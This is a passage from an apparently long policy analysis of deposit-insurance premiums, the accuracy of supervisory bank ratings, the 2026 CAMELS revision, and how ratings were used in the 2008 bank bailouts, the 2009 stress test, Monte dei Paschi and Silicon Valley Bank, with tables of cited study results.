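US branches of foreign banks were mostly outside the insurance system and paid no premium, so they took over the trade. They had about $1.5 trillion of assets, compared with more than $10 trillion at US banks, but took roughly two thirds of the reserves the Federal Reserve added between September 2010 and mid-2012. They funded these largely with money from their own offices abroad.

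Two other events in the same period could have raised deposits without any change in premiums. The Federal Reserve bought about $600 billion of government bonds, and some of the sellers put the proceeds in US banks. Congress had also temporarily extended unlimited insurance to deposits that paid no interest. The comparison between insured and uninsured banks is more convincing, because both could hold the new reserves. Reserves as a share of assets grew by about 5 percentage points more at uninsured banks, after adjusting for size and nationality. The study found no significant difference during the Federal Reserve's earlier round of bond-buying, before the premium changed.

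Kreicher and colleagues also compared insured and uninsured offices of the same foreign banks, which controls for differences in the parents' financial health. The gap between them was about 6.5 points, but the sample had only 154 offices and the estimate is imprecise.

The change probably reduced one kind of risk for the insured banks, since ordinary deposits are usually more stable than overnight borrowing from professional investors. But much of the overnight borrowing continued at institutions that the FDIC doesn't insure. Foreign banks also hold many dollar assets outside the United States, which they can't readily use as collateral at the Federal Reserve. Kreicher and colleagues conclude that the effect on global financial stability was "at best ambiguous."

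### Safe assets that earn too little

A charge on all of a bank's assets takes the largest share of income from the safest ones. A premium of 6 basis points takes about 1 percent of the income from a loan that earns 5 percent, but about a quarter of the income from a reserve balance that earns 0.25 percent.

Kim and Rezende (2019), in *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage*, studied whether premiums affect how much banks with between $100 million and $5 billion of assets keep in reserves. They relied on a bend in the premium schedule that applied from 2011 to 2016. The FDIC's formula gave each bank in the safest category a rate, but no bank paid less than 5 basis points. Banks with formula rates of 4 and 4.5 both paid 5, while above 5, each extra basis point in the formula rate added one to the premium. If premiums affect reserves, the relationship between reserves and the formula rate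 should bend at 5 as well.

A premium increase of 1 basis point reduced the average bank's reserves above the legal requirement from about $5.6 million to $0.8 million and raised its overnight lending to other banks from about $4 million to $17 million. The published version, *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Bank Risk* (2023), describes this as a search for yield, in which banks exchange an asset with no credit risk for one with some.

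The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in reserves runs from 45 to 99 percent. The explanation is a little puzzling, because the average rate on overnight loans between banks was below what the Federal Reserve paid on reserves in those years, though small banks may have lent at better rates than the average. The sums are small for banks of this size, and overnight loans to other banks are not very risky, so the finding matters more as a sign that a premium can discourage safe assets as well as dangerous ones.

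The same data are less encouraging about whether premiums lead banks to reduce risk. A bank with a formula rate just above the floor of 5 basis points could save money by improving its ratios until the rate reached 5, but improving them further would save nothing more. If many banks had aimed for the lowest premium, an unusual number should have had formula rates of exactly 5 basis points. Kim and Rezende found no such cluster. They take this as a sign that banks can't control their formula rates precisely, which is plausible because the formula combines several ratios and examiners' grades. A few basis points may also have been too small a saving to justify the effort.

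### When premiums rise late, or not at all

When a bank's risk rises faster than its premiums, insurance becomes a better bargain, so the bank has reason to collect more insured deposits. *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply* (2025) tests this with data on US banks from 1986 to 2023, using the share of bad loans to measure risk. When that share was one standard deviation higher, a bank had 1.7 percent more deposits, a larger proportion of them was insured, and the bank paid slightly higher interest. The higher interest suggests that the banks were seeking deposits, since a bank could have paid less if depositors were already eager to use it.

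Taking more deposits might itself lead to bad loans, so the paper also predicts each bank's bad loans from the types of lending it did three years earlier and the later national default rate for each type. This method gives an increase in deposits of 16.1 percent instead of 1.7, so it is hard to say how big the effect is. Troubled banks may also turn to insured depositors because other lenders have left them, whatever the insurance costs. On either explanation, their premiums did not rise enough to stop them from taking more deposits.

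Raising premiums late can also slow lending. An FDIC working paper, reported by the ABA Banking Journal in August 2022, used credit unions as a comparison group to study premium increases in 2008 and 2009. Bank lending growth fell by 1.6 percent in the quarter after a rise of 7 basis points, and by 2 percent at banks with less than $100 million of assets. Credit unions serve different borrowers, so their lending may not match what banks would have done without the increases. But the result supports the concern that raising premiums in a recession can make the recession worse. The slower growth also doesn't show that banks made safer loans.

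### Comparisons between countries

At the end of 2018, fewer than half of the members of the International Association of Deposit Insurers used any form of risk-based premium, so researchers can compare countries with and without them. Shoukry cites two studies, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) and Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2003), which found that banks shift less risk to the insurer in countries with risk-based premiums.

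Comparing countries is difficult because they don't choose their systems at random. A government with capable examiners and reliable courts can run risk-based premiums more easily, but its banks would probably be safer under a flat rate too, so the premiums would look more effective than they are. Other countries adopt risk-based premiums after a crisis, as the United States did in 1991. Researchers who compare the crisis with the recovery may credit the premiums with an improvement that would have happened anyway. If they compare countries at a single point in time, the premiums may look harmful because countries with troubled banks adopted them.

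Newer work has mostly examined how much protection banks have rather than what they pay for it, and its results conflict. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) describes research by the sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, who found that larger government backstops were associated with less dangerous risk-taking. *The Economics of Network-Based Deposit Insurance* (Kim, Kundu and Purnanandam, 2025) studies US banks that split large deposits among themselves so that insurance covers more of the money. These banks kept more of their deposits in the 2023 crisis and paid lower interest, but they also took on greater risk. Neither study shows whether higher premiums would have changed the banks' behavior.

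### How large the incentive is

The banks that Kim and Rezende studied earned an average of 1.06 percent of assets a year and had capital of 10.7 percent of assets. A similar bank with $1 billion of assets would have an annual profit of $10.6 million and a premium base of about $893 million. The table compares some differences in premiums with that profit.

| Difference between lowest and highest rate | Basis points | Cost per year | Share of profit |
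|---|---|---|---|
| Banks in the safest category, 2011–16 | 4 | $0.36 million | 3% |
| Small banks rated 1 or 2, current schedule | 13 | $1.2 million | 11% |
| All established small banks, current schedule | 27 | $2.4 million | 23% |

A bank would notice the last amount, but it would have to be in serious trouble to move across that whole range, and by then it might have no profit left. Most banks face amounts closer to those in the first two rows.

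Premium differences have also been small compared with what the insurance is worth. A method by Duffie and colleagues (2003), cited in *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply*, estimates the fair premium from the extra interest that investors demand on a bank's short-term debt. If that is 100 basis points (1 percentage point), and the insurer would lose half as much per dollar as those investors in a failure, the fair premium is about 50 basis points. The method gave fair premiums as high as 64 basis points for 2002, when most banks paid between 0 and 3.

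Shoukry argues that fairly small differences in premiums may be enough to change banks' behavior, because the premium gap cost thrift-fund members far more than banks normally earn by taking extra risk. The estimate of those earnings comes from comparing banks that paid the same premium but differed somewhat in risk. It is a reasonable guide for a healthy bank deciding whether to make slightly riskier loans.

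This evidence is much less informative about a bank close to failing. In the option example, a bank with $5 of equity for every $100 of assets gained $1.50, or 150 basis points, by doubling the volatility of its assets. That is almost six times the increase from the lowest current premium to the highest. Even with equity of $9.50, the gain was 75 basis points, about three times the largest possible increase. This fits the finding that risk-shifting persisted mainly at banks with little capital. Premiums of the present size can influence ordinary lending decisions, but keeping a weak bank from taking excessive risks requires capital requirements and examiners who can intervene.

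## How well supervisory ratings measure risk

Premiums influence weak banks least, so the government relies on examiners' ratings to identify them. Examiners can mistakenly give a good rating to a bank that later fails, which costs the insurer money. They can also give a poor rating to a bank that would have survived, and that bank may needlessly lose its brokered deposits and cheap emergency credit.

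False alarms in supervisory ratings are hard to count. In the FDIC's data for 1985 to 2000, fewer than 7 percent of the well-capitalized banks rated 4 or 5 failed within five years. The rest look like false alarms, but some of them were probably in danger of failing and survived because the bad rating made them raise capital or stop making doubtful loans.

### How quickly ratings go stale

Most banks get a full examination every 12 or 18 months, and their ratings usually stay the same in between, but banks publish accounts every quarter. Cole and Gunther (1998), in *Predicting Bank Failures*, used this difference to work out how long a rating stays useful. They built a statistical model that estimated each bank's chance of failing from its published accounts, then compared how well the model and examiners' ratings predicted failures in the banking crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

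A fair comparison requires both methods to flag the same number of banks. For example, if examiners have rated 100 banks 4 or 5, those banks can be compared with the 100 that the model ranks as riskiest. The better list is the one that includes more of the banks that later fail.

Recent ratings performed well in this kind of test, but once a rating was more than about six months old, the model usually predicted failure better. A bank examined every 18 months has a rating older than that for two thirds of the time.

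Up to 188 more community banks may qualify for the 18-month exam cycle under a new housing law, according to an official estimate reported in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026). The longer cycle is only for smaller banks in good condition, which are less likely to decline suddenly, but one that does decline can keep its good rating for longer.

### What examiners know that the accounts leave out

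A year-old rating may predict failure less well than new accounts do, but combining the two may still improve the forecast. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, measured how much a bank's last rating helped in assessing its current condition when added to its recent accounts. They found that the old rating was still somewhat useful after 6 to 12 quarters, much longer than Cole and Gunther's result might suggest.

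The two studies are compatible. Hirtle and Lopez's gives good reason to keep using an old rating, though not on its own, given Cole and Gunther's results. The FDIC's premium formulas already combine ratings with financial data, while the discount window relies more heavily on the rating.

Ratings also contain information about risk that a bank's capital does not. Among the well-capitalized banks in the FDIC's data, those rated 4 or 5 failed almost nine times as often as those rated 1 or 2. A detailed model of the banks' accounts would explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, the FFIEC cites Correia and colleagues (2025), whose work suggests that ratings have been more informative about failure than balance sheet measures alone.

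Berger, Davies and Flannery's *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (1998) found that, overall, supervisors' assessments of large US banking companies predicted changes in performance much less accurately than bond and stock markets did, except perhaps when an inspection was recent. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each knew things that the other did not. The FFIEC cites this study too, as evidence that clear ratings help managers understand their own bank, but it doesn't mention that the markets predicted changes in performance more accurately.

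*The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues, 2001) is more favorable to examiners. It found that their ratings contained information that took several months to reach the prices of banks' bonds. In any case, most small banks have no widely traded shares or bonds, so no market price could replace the rating.

### The same bank under different examiners

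A rating used as a condition for state support should also treat similar banks alike, whoever examines them. This is hard to check by comparing banks under different regulators, because a bank can choose its regulator by choosing its type of charter, and lenient regulators may attract weaker banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) separates the examiner's effect on a rating from the bank's condition by comparing federal and state examinations of the same bank. At many state-chartered banks, the FDIC or the Federal Reserve leads one examination and the state regulator leads the next, on a schedule set in advance. A bank's loans and managers change little from one examination to the next, so if its rating regularly gets worse under federal examiners and better under state examiners, the examiners are the likely cause.

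Federal examiners were considerably tougher, downgrading banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also upgraded banks more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. When the rotation moved banks to federal examiners, the banks reported worse assets, higher capital ratios and lower profits relative to their assets.

Cole and Gunther's model worked well partly because banks' accounts were reasonably accurate, but banks seem to report their bad loans more fully when a strict examiner is checking. If regulators relied on the model and examined banks less, the accounts the model uses might become less accurate.

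Whether a bank near a threshold keeps its privileges could depend on the order of the rotation. If state examiners would downgrade 5 out of 100 banks, and federal examiners would downgrade those 5 and another 5, the second group would keep or lose their privileges depending on whose turn it was. The rotation mostly involves banks in reasonable condition, so the study is most relevant to the line between ratings of 2 and 3, and less relevant to the one between 3 and 4.

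The difference in ratings alone doesn't show which examiners were right, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at how banks fared. In states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay government aid. This suggests that the tougher ratings were more accurate. The evidence is weaker than that from the rotation, though, because it compares different states, and those with lenient examiners may also have had weaker economies.

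Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations for the leniency. State and federal examiners appeared to give different weight to local economic conditions, and differences in resources explained some of the gap. The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped banks would hire them.

It makes sense that local conditions affect state regulators' ratings. Businesses in the state suffer immediately if a tough rating leads a bank to cut its lending, whereas much of the loss from a costly failure caused by a lenient rating falls on the FDIC's fund, which banks across the country pay for. A state regulator may have good reasons to protect local lending, but a rating adjusted for that purpose reflects more than the bank's risk.

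### The argument over the management grade

Banks dispute the management component of CAMELS ratings more than any other, because it depends most on judgment. It is also the component most similar to an AI safety audit, since both assess how well a company controls risks that may not have caused losses yet.

Banks complain that examiners have used the management grade to punish paperwork failings. The FFIEC's member agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management component had influenced the composite rating most, particularly in recent years. According to Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), separate reviews of money-laundering controls, consumer protection and information systems have often led to management downgrades at financially sound banks.

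Such downgrades can hurt borrowers as well as banks. The FFIEC cites a 2017 study by Kupiec, Lee and Rosenfeld in which downgraded banks had much lower loan growth, after controlling for some other differences. Slower growth may be the right result if the bank was dangerous, but if its only fault was an incomplete manual, customers lost credit without any gain in safety.

The management grade could follow the composite closely even if examiners weighed all six components equally, because bad managers tend to produce bad loans, low profits and thin capital. The agencies' analysis therefore does not show that examiners gave management too much weight. A better test would be to take banks with poor management grades but good grades for everything else, and see how many later got into trouble. The FFIEC did not report such a test in its notice.

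Defenders of the management grade argue that poor management shows up before losses do. The OCC's *Bank Failure* (1988), a review of national banks that had failed or come close to it, found weak management and poor board oversight at most of them. Hindsight weakens this evidence, because reviewers who know that a bank failed will usually find something wrong with how it was run. DeYoung's *Management Quality and X-Inefficiency in National Banks* (1998) avoids this problem. It found that banks with good management grades had lower estimated costs than banks with poor ones, after adjusting for differences in their business. The grade therefore reflects how efficiently a bank is run, though an efficient bank is not necessarily safe.

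In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren cite Silicon Valley Bank, which began exceeding its own limits on interest rate risk in 2017, six years before it failed. In a comment letter quoted in American Banker's *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (2026), David Herndon, the Kansas banking commissioner, calls management the most important of the six CAMELS components. He also objects to removing management succession from the factors examiners consider. His point is probably strongest for small banks, where losing one or two people can leave nobody able to run the business.

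The best argument for a broad management grade is that the other five components already cover most of what the accounts show. If examiners can lower the management grade only after the bank's figures deteriorate, the grade will add little to a statistical model based on those figures. The evidence that ratings predict failure better than accounts do comes from ratings that included the broader view of management. The FFIEC admits that its revision could make ratings less informative, but considers this unlikely.

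### What the 2026 revision changes

The FFIEC proposed its revision in May 2026. The table compares the proposal with the existing text.

| | 1996 text | May 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of management in the composite | Special consideration | No special consideration |
| Management grade of 3 or worse | Possible whenever risk management is unsatisfactory for the bank's activities | Weaknesses must generally result in "material financial risk" |
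| Factors in the management grade | Include succession, response to auditors and supervisors, and service to the community | Omit all of these |
| Composite of 3 | Possible for weak risk management, or for managers who can't or won't fix problems in time | Requires weak financial performance, risk management that creates material financial risk, or significant lawbreaking |
| Composite of 4 | Serious financial or managerial deficiencies | "Deficient" financial performance |
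| Reviews of money-laundering controls, consumer protection and information systems | Often affect the management grade | Count only if they affect the bank's overall condition, pose material financial risk or reveal significant lawbreaking |
| Factors not on the list | Examiners may consider them | Only in exceptional cases or when business practices change, with written reasons |

A bank with no material financial risk could still get a 3 for management if its financial reports were unreliable, it had failed to safeguard its assets or it had seriously broken the law. Examiners would continue to consider whether one person dominates the bank and whether its executives have conflicts of interest or excessive pay.

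Some changes would make the other components more specific. For market risk, examiners would look at how recent rate changes had affected the bank's interest income. For liquidity, a bank's emergency plans should include confirmed access to reliable lenders, which is useful to check before a run.

On December 4, the FFIEC announced a final version that keeps the basic structure of the existing system. Its stated aim, much the same as in May, was to focus ratings on whatever materially affects a bank's financial condition and risk. The FFIEC did not explain in the announcement how it had dealt with the main objections to the proposal, including the lack of a definition of "material financial risk".

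The FFIEC can only recommend that its members adopt the final version, and the announcement set no deadline. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly. Until it adopts a revision, its examiners will keep using the current system, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

Examiners may change their habits before the text changes. In August, the OCC and the FDIC finalized separate standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). According to the law firm Fredrikson, the Federal Reserve told examiners in a memo not to give management more weight than other components in the composite rating.

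### What counts as a material financial risk

The FFIEC received more than 60 comment letters, and writers on both sides complained that the proposal never defined its central term. William Mellin, head of the New York Credit Union Association, warned that this omission could preserve the discretion the FFIEC was trying to limit. The American Bankers Association supported the proposal's direction but asked for definitions of the term and of "significant non-compliance" with the law, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Community bankers quoted by Banking Dive feared that examiners might interpret the term differently depending on a bank's size.

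The disagreement is partly about whether a risk should affect a bank's rating before it has caused damage. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $100 million of capital. It owns $600 million of long-term bonds that would lose a tenth of their value if interest rates rose by 2 percentage points, and its managers have no plan for this. Rates have not risen yet, so its accounts show no problem. But a rise of that size would cost the bank $60 million, more than half its capital.

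The proposal seems to let examiners act in this case. It treats material financial risk as an alternative to visible deterioration, which implies that the risk can exist before the accounts get worse. Examiners could also quantify this risk. The danger from a chief executive whom nobody dares to contradict, or from a risk department that has no head, would be much harder to quantify. If examiners have to justify a downgrade in numbers, these are the warnings they are most likely to drop.

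James Hunsanger, an executive at a Michigan credit union, proposed a compromise. Examiners could count a weakness if objective evidence showed that it was reasonably likely to create material financial risk if left uncorrected. Hickenlooper and Warren wanted the ratings to include risks that "could develop into material financial risks". Their wording would protect early warnings, but it puts almost no limit on what examiners could count, since nearly any failing could develop into a serious one. Hunsanger's version is better because it requires evidence without making examiners wait for losses.

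The Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, wanted to go further than the FFIEC and abolish the management grade, so that poor governance would affect a rating only through its effect on financial risk. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said in May that the FFIEC's proposal did not do enough to stop examiners from counting the same problem under both management and another component. In a letter published by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2026), state supervisors supported the proposal but wanted to keep a strong management grade. They also asked for training so that state and federal examiners would apply the new text consistently. Given what Agarwal and colleagues found, examiners would need that training under any definition.

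Flagstar Bank's general counsel, Peter Sullivan, raised a more basic objection. The agencies created the ratings as an internal tool for deciding which banks needed attention, but premiums and legal powers came to depend on them. He argued that the agencies must therefore either adopt the system as a formal rule or stop attaching such consequences to it. An examiner's rough judgment is good enough for deciding which bank to visit next. But whether or not Sullivan is right about the law, a bank that could lose its funding because of its rating will reasonably want clearer standards.

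### Banks near a gate

If the agencies adopt the new definitions as proposed, two kinds of banks would benefit most.

In one example, a bank has sound finances but weak controls, and examiners now give it a 3 for both its management and composite ratings. If the weaknesses create no material financial risk, both ratings should rise to 2. The bank would then meet the ratings requirement for "well managed" status, which lets its parent company expand more freely.

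The saving on premiums would be modest. For instance, a small bank whose ratios give it a premium rate of 6 basis points has to pay at least 8 basis points while its composite rating is 3. If its rating improved to 2, it could pay 6 basis points and save $200,000 a year on a premium base of $1 billion. The bank would probably value its freedom to make acquisitions more than this saving.

The other is a bank rated 3 that has severe management problems but still reports decent profits and capital. Under the 1996 text, examiners could lower its rating to 4 if managerial deficiencies made its overall performance unsatisfactory. The proposed definition of a 4 requires deficient financial performance. The FFIEC's explanation is looser, since it rules out a 4 only for weaknesses that cause neither visible deterioration nor material financial risk. Examiners could therefore disagree about whether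 a bank with large hidden risks and healthy profits can get a 4.

If the bank stays at 3, it avoids most of the restrictions that come with a 4. Imposing them would be a serious mistake if the management problems are harmless, but if the problems are early signs of trouble, a 3 lets the bank keep borrowing on easy terms and growing until the losses appear.

The gates themselves would be just as abrupt as before, but banks would now argue with their examiners about whether a weakness was material.

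### The easier test for large banking companies

The Federal Reserve had already made a similar change for the largest banking companies, mostly those with at least $100 billion of assets. It rates these companies separately from their banks, on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The two failing grades are Deficient-1 and the more serious Deficient-2. Before the change, a company lost its "well managed" status if it received a single Deficient-1.

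On November 5, 2025, the Federal Reserve Board voted six to one to end that rule, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). A company with one Deficient-1 rating can now still count as well managed, but it loses that status if it gets two, or a single Deficient-2. The change took effect on January 16, 2026.

A company with one Deficient-1 rating no longer faces limits on its activities and acquisitions, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Federal Reserve also stopped presuming that such a company should face enforcement action and now decides case by case. It still presumes this for a company with a Deficient-2 rating, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers* (2025).

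Governor Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. He had argued when the Board proposed the change that it would increase risk by removing the presumption that companies will fix significant deficiencies. Bowman replied that ratings should reflect a company's overall condition rather than an isolated problem, according to RegReport's *Controversial rating framework easing 'well-managed' score for large BHCs finalized by Fed* (2025). Her argument is stronger for a minor fault than for a Deficient-1, which is by definition a failing grade. A company with plenty of capital and cash can now fail on governance and controls and still make acquisitions, even though these would make the company harder to control.

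*Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion of assets counted as well managed by June 2026, up sharply from 2024. That is poor evidence that the companies became safer, because the new test would have raised the figure even if none of them had changed. The new test doesn't affect access to the discount window. Passing it also isn't always enough for a parent company to keep its full powers, because its banks need composite and management ratings of at least 2, according to Debevoise. The CAMELS revision would make those ratings easier to get as well.

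## What happened to ratings and conditions in the crises of 2008 and 2023

Ratings and conditions matter most in a crisis, when many banks need support at once and a refusal can do the most damage. Studies of how well ratings predict failure don't measure whether officials act on them under that pressure. Detailed records exist for 2008 and 2023 because auditors and inspectors general later reviewed the supervisors' files.

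### Choosing banks for public capital in 2008

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks to rebuild their capital. Its Capital Purchase Program eventually invested $205 billion in 707 institutions. Only viable banks were eligible, and the Treasury relied on each bank's federal regulator to judge viability, largely from CAMELS ratings and financial ratios.

*Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes how regulators screened banks' applications for public money. Regulators gave banks with the best ratings presumptive approval and sent their applications straight to the Treasury. A council of the four federal regulators voted on banks with lower ratings or other problems. The weakest banks got a presumptive denial. Regulators had to judge each bank without counting the public money it had requested, but they could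 count a signed merger agreement or a confirmed private investment in its favor.

The table shows the ratings of 567 institutions that GAO reviewed, all funded by the end of April 2009. It also shows ratings from an inspector general's report, *Controls Over the FDIC’s Processing of Capital Purchase Program Applications* (2009), for 408 institutions that the FDIC had recommended by mid-January.

| Composite rating | Funded institutions | Institutions the FDIC recommended |
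|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 19% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | 7% | 5% |
| 4 or 5 | None | None |

GAO found no bank rated 4 or 5 among those that got money, so the cutoff held. But many of the ratings dated from before the worst of the crisis. On average, the ratings were nine months old when the banks applied, and a quarter were more than a year old. By Cole and Gunther's measure, a nine-month-old rating was already stale, and conditions in 2008 were changing unusually fast. Regulators knew this and often used preliminary results from examinations in progress or made short visits. It is hard to check how often they did so, because 104 of the 567 files had no examination date.

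GAO also identified 66 institutions, 12 percent of its sample, that were weaker than the others when officials approved them. Officials had cited an offsetting strength, such as good management or plenty of capital, for almost all of these. Only four institutions in the program had failed by October 2010, though about a fifth had missed at least one payment to the Treasury. The public capital helped keep the banks open, so the low number of failures is weak evidence that regulators chose well.

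Much less is known about the banks that were not admitted. Regulators encouraged weak applicants to withdraw, and some regional offices did this without review by headquarters. The Treasury did not track who withdrew or why, so it could not tell whether different regulators had treated similar banks alike, or how many sound banks they had turned away.

Ratings decided which smaller banks got capital, but the largest banks never went through this process. The Treasury included nine major institutions when it announced the program, because officials considered them essential to a financial system that had almost stopped working. It approved $125 billion for them, about 61 percent of all the money the program invested. Two of the nine, Citigroup and Bank of America, needed another $20 billion each within about three months.

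### Whether political connections helped

Regulators had a lot of discretion over banks near the cutoff, and some applicants had political connections in Washington. *The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) studied 537 publicly traded firms eligible for the program, about 80 percent of which applied. It left out the largest investments and compared applicants with similar finances.

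| Connection | Increase in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at a bank regulator or the Treasury | 9.1 percentage points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance committee | 6.3 points |
| Lobbying spending one standard deviation higher, adjusted for size | 7.6 points |
| Campaign contributions one standard deviation higher, adjusted for size | 5.0 points |

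Connected banks might have been better in ways the data missed, since CAMELS ratings are secret and the researchers had to rely on published figures. To test for this, they looked at connections that should have been useless, such as a director with regulatory ties who had left before the crisis, or contributions to congressional candidates who lost. These had little effect on approval.

After getting the money, the most connected 25% of recipients did worse than the least connected 25%, though the two groups had performed about equally well before. The most connected group's quarterly return on assets fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the least connected group's, and its quarterly stock returns fell by 1.4 percentage points. If connections had helped by giving officials better information about a bank, the connected banks should have done better.

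Favoritism is the most natural explanation, although the study does not show how it worked in any particular case. The bailout's special inspector general (SIGTARP) examined outside inquiries about applications and reported in *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls* that officials gave one applicant that was the subject of such an inquiry more leeway than others, but stayed within the law. The effect of 5 to 9 percentage points is also modest compared with the effect of the ratings, since a bank rated 4 or 5 had almost no chance however well connected it was.

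### What approved banks did next

Even a well-chosen bank may take more risk once it knows the government will support it. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, compared banks that regulators approved for the program with similar banks they rejected. Approved banks shifted their lending toward riskier mortgages and corporate borrowers but did not lend significantly more in total. They also bought riskier securities, and the average yield on their investments rose by 31.5 percent relative to other banks.

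These banks took more risk even though their capital ratios made them look safer. Their average capital rose from 9.9 to 10.9 percent of assets, but the average beta of their shares, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009. Other banks' betas hardly changed. If these banks had kept the same assets, the extra capital should have reduced their average beta to roughly 0.73. Most of the new risk was within categories that the capital rules treated alike, so the banks could take it without lowering their capital ratios.

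Regulators may have picked banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Banks that won approval but never took the money increased their risk by a similar amount to those that took it, so neither the capital itself nor pressure from officials to lend is likely to have caused the change. Both groups had won approval, which was a sign to each bank and its investors that the government considered it worth saving.

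Duchin and Sosyura also used political connections to separate the effect of approval from that of the banks' other characteristics. This method works only if connections affect risk-taking through approval alone. A connected bank might also take more risk because it expects help in the next crisis, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

### The 2009 stress test

By early 2009 investors doubted that the largest US banks had enough capital, even with the Treasury's money. The Federal Reserve and other regulators responded by testing the 19 bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets, which held about two thirds of the industry's total.

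Each company estimated its losses and earnings for 2009 and 2010 in two scenarios. In the worse one, unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010 and house prices fell by 22 percent in 2009. Supervisors compared the estimates across companies and changed those that looked too optimistic. They then calculated how much capital each company needed at that point to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4 percent of risk-weighted assets and a broader capital measure of at least 6 percent.

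For example, a company might have $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $30 billion of common equity. In the worse scenario it loses $60 billion on its loans and securities but earns $45 billion from its other business. Its equity falls to $15 billion, or 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets. It needs $20 billion to meet the standard, so it has to raise $5 billion.

The regulators published the results for each company on May 7, 2009. In the worse scenario, the 19 companies would lose about $600 billion over the two years. Ten of them needed a total of $185 billion more capital as of the end of 2008. Asset sales, share conversions and earnings since then had covered $110 billion, leaving about $75 billion to raise. Bank of America needed $34 billion of that.

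The companies had six months to find the money, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not raise from private investors. Nine of the ten managed without that help. The Treasury put more capital into the tenth, the car lender GMAC, through its program for the auto industry. It closed its offer to cover shortfalls without using it.

In this test, a bad result gave a company a claim to support, whereas in most of the arrangements described so far a bank with a bad result loses it. That helped the regulators be honest, since they could announce that Bank of America was $34 billion short of capital without much risk of starting a run. Without the offer of support, the test might have caused the panic it was supposed to end, or tempted officials to soften the results.

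The offer was also a promise to investors that the government would not let any of the 19 run out of capital, and such promises create moral hazard. It is hard to say how much the test itself achieved, because bank shares had begun to recover in March, two months before the results. The published figures, the Treasury's promise and the improving economy also all made it easier to raise money.

### Europe's solvency condition

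The European Union later wrote a narrower version of this arrangement into law. Under its 2014 directive on failing banks, a bank that needs exceptional public support normally counts as failing, and its shareholders and creditors must absorb losses before taxpayers do. The directive makes an exception for "precautionary recapitalization", in which a government puts capital into a bank that is still solvent. The bank's weakness must threaten the wider economy, and the support must be temporary. The support cannot cover losses the bank has already made or is likely to make soon, and it cannot exceed a capital shortfall found in a stress test, asset review or similar exercise.

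The European Central Bank treats a bank as solvent for this purpose if it meets its minimum capital requirements at the time and would have enough capital in the stress test's baseline scenario. A government can therefore pay for a shortfall that appears only in the unlikely adverse scenario.

European authorities applied this rule to the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena. The bank's capital fell below zero in the adverse scenario of the July 2016 European stress test. In December it failed to raise €5 billion from private investors and asked for public support. The European Central Bank judged it solvent and calculated a shortfall of €8.8 billion. On July 4, 2017 the European Commission allowed Italy to put in €5.4 billion. Shareholders and junior bondholders contributed €4.3 billion, but Italy used part of its €5.4 billion to compensate small investors who had held the junior bonds.

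Monte dei Paschi met the formal conditions, but it was a doubtful example of a sound bank facing an unlikely recession. It lost more than €3 billion in both 2016 and 2017, much of it on bad loans it had made years before. Officials had to divide its losses into likely ones, which private investors should bear, and hypothetical ones, which the state could cover. A small change in the estimated value of its old loans could have moved billions of euros from one category to the other. The support was also not very temporary, since Italy put in another €1.6 billion in 2022 and began to sell its shares only in late 2023.

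Two smaller Italian banks, Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, had also asked for precautionary capital. In June 2017 the European Central Bank declared them failing or likely to fail, which made them ineligible. Italy closed them under its own insolvency law and provided €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees to help another bank take over their business. The solvency condition affected how the government helped and which investors lost money, but the government still spent public money on the banks that failed it.

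### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the venture capital firms that fund them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021. Over 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that would lose value if interest rates rose.

The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank together with California's regulator, published a review of its own supervision in April 2023. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, adds the full history of the bank's ratings. The table combines the two reviews.

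| Date | Warning or event | Composite | Management | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Examiners note that SVB's funding is concentrated and could leave at short notice | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| May 2021 | Examiners say that growth is outpacing risk management | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity management | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| May 2022 | Examiners tell the company that its risk management program is not effective | 2 | 2 | 1 |
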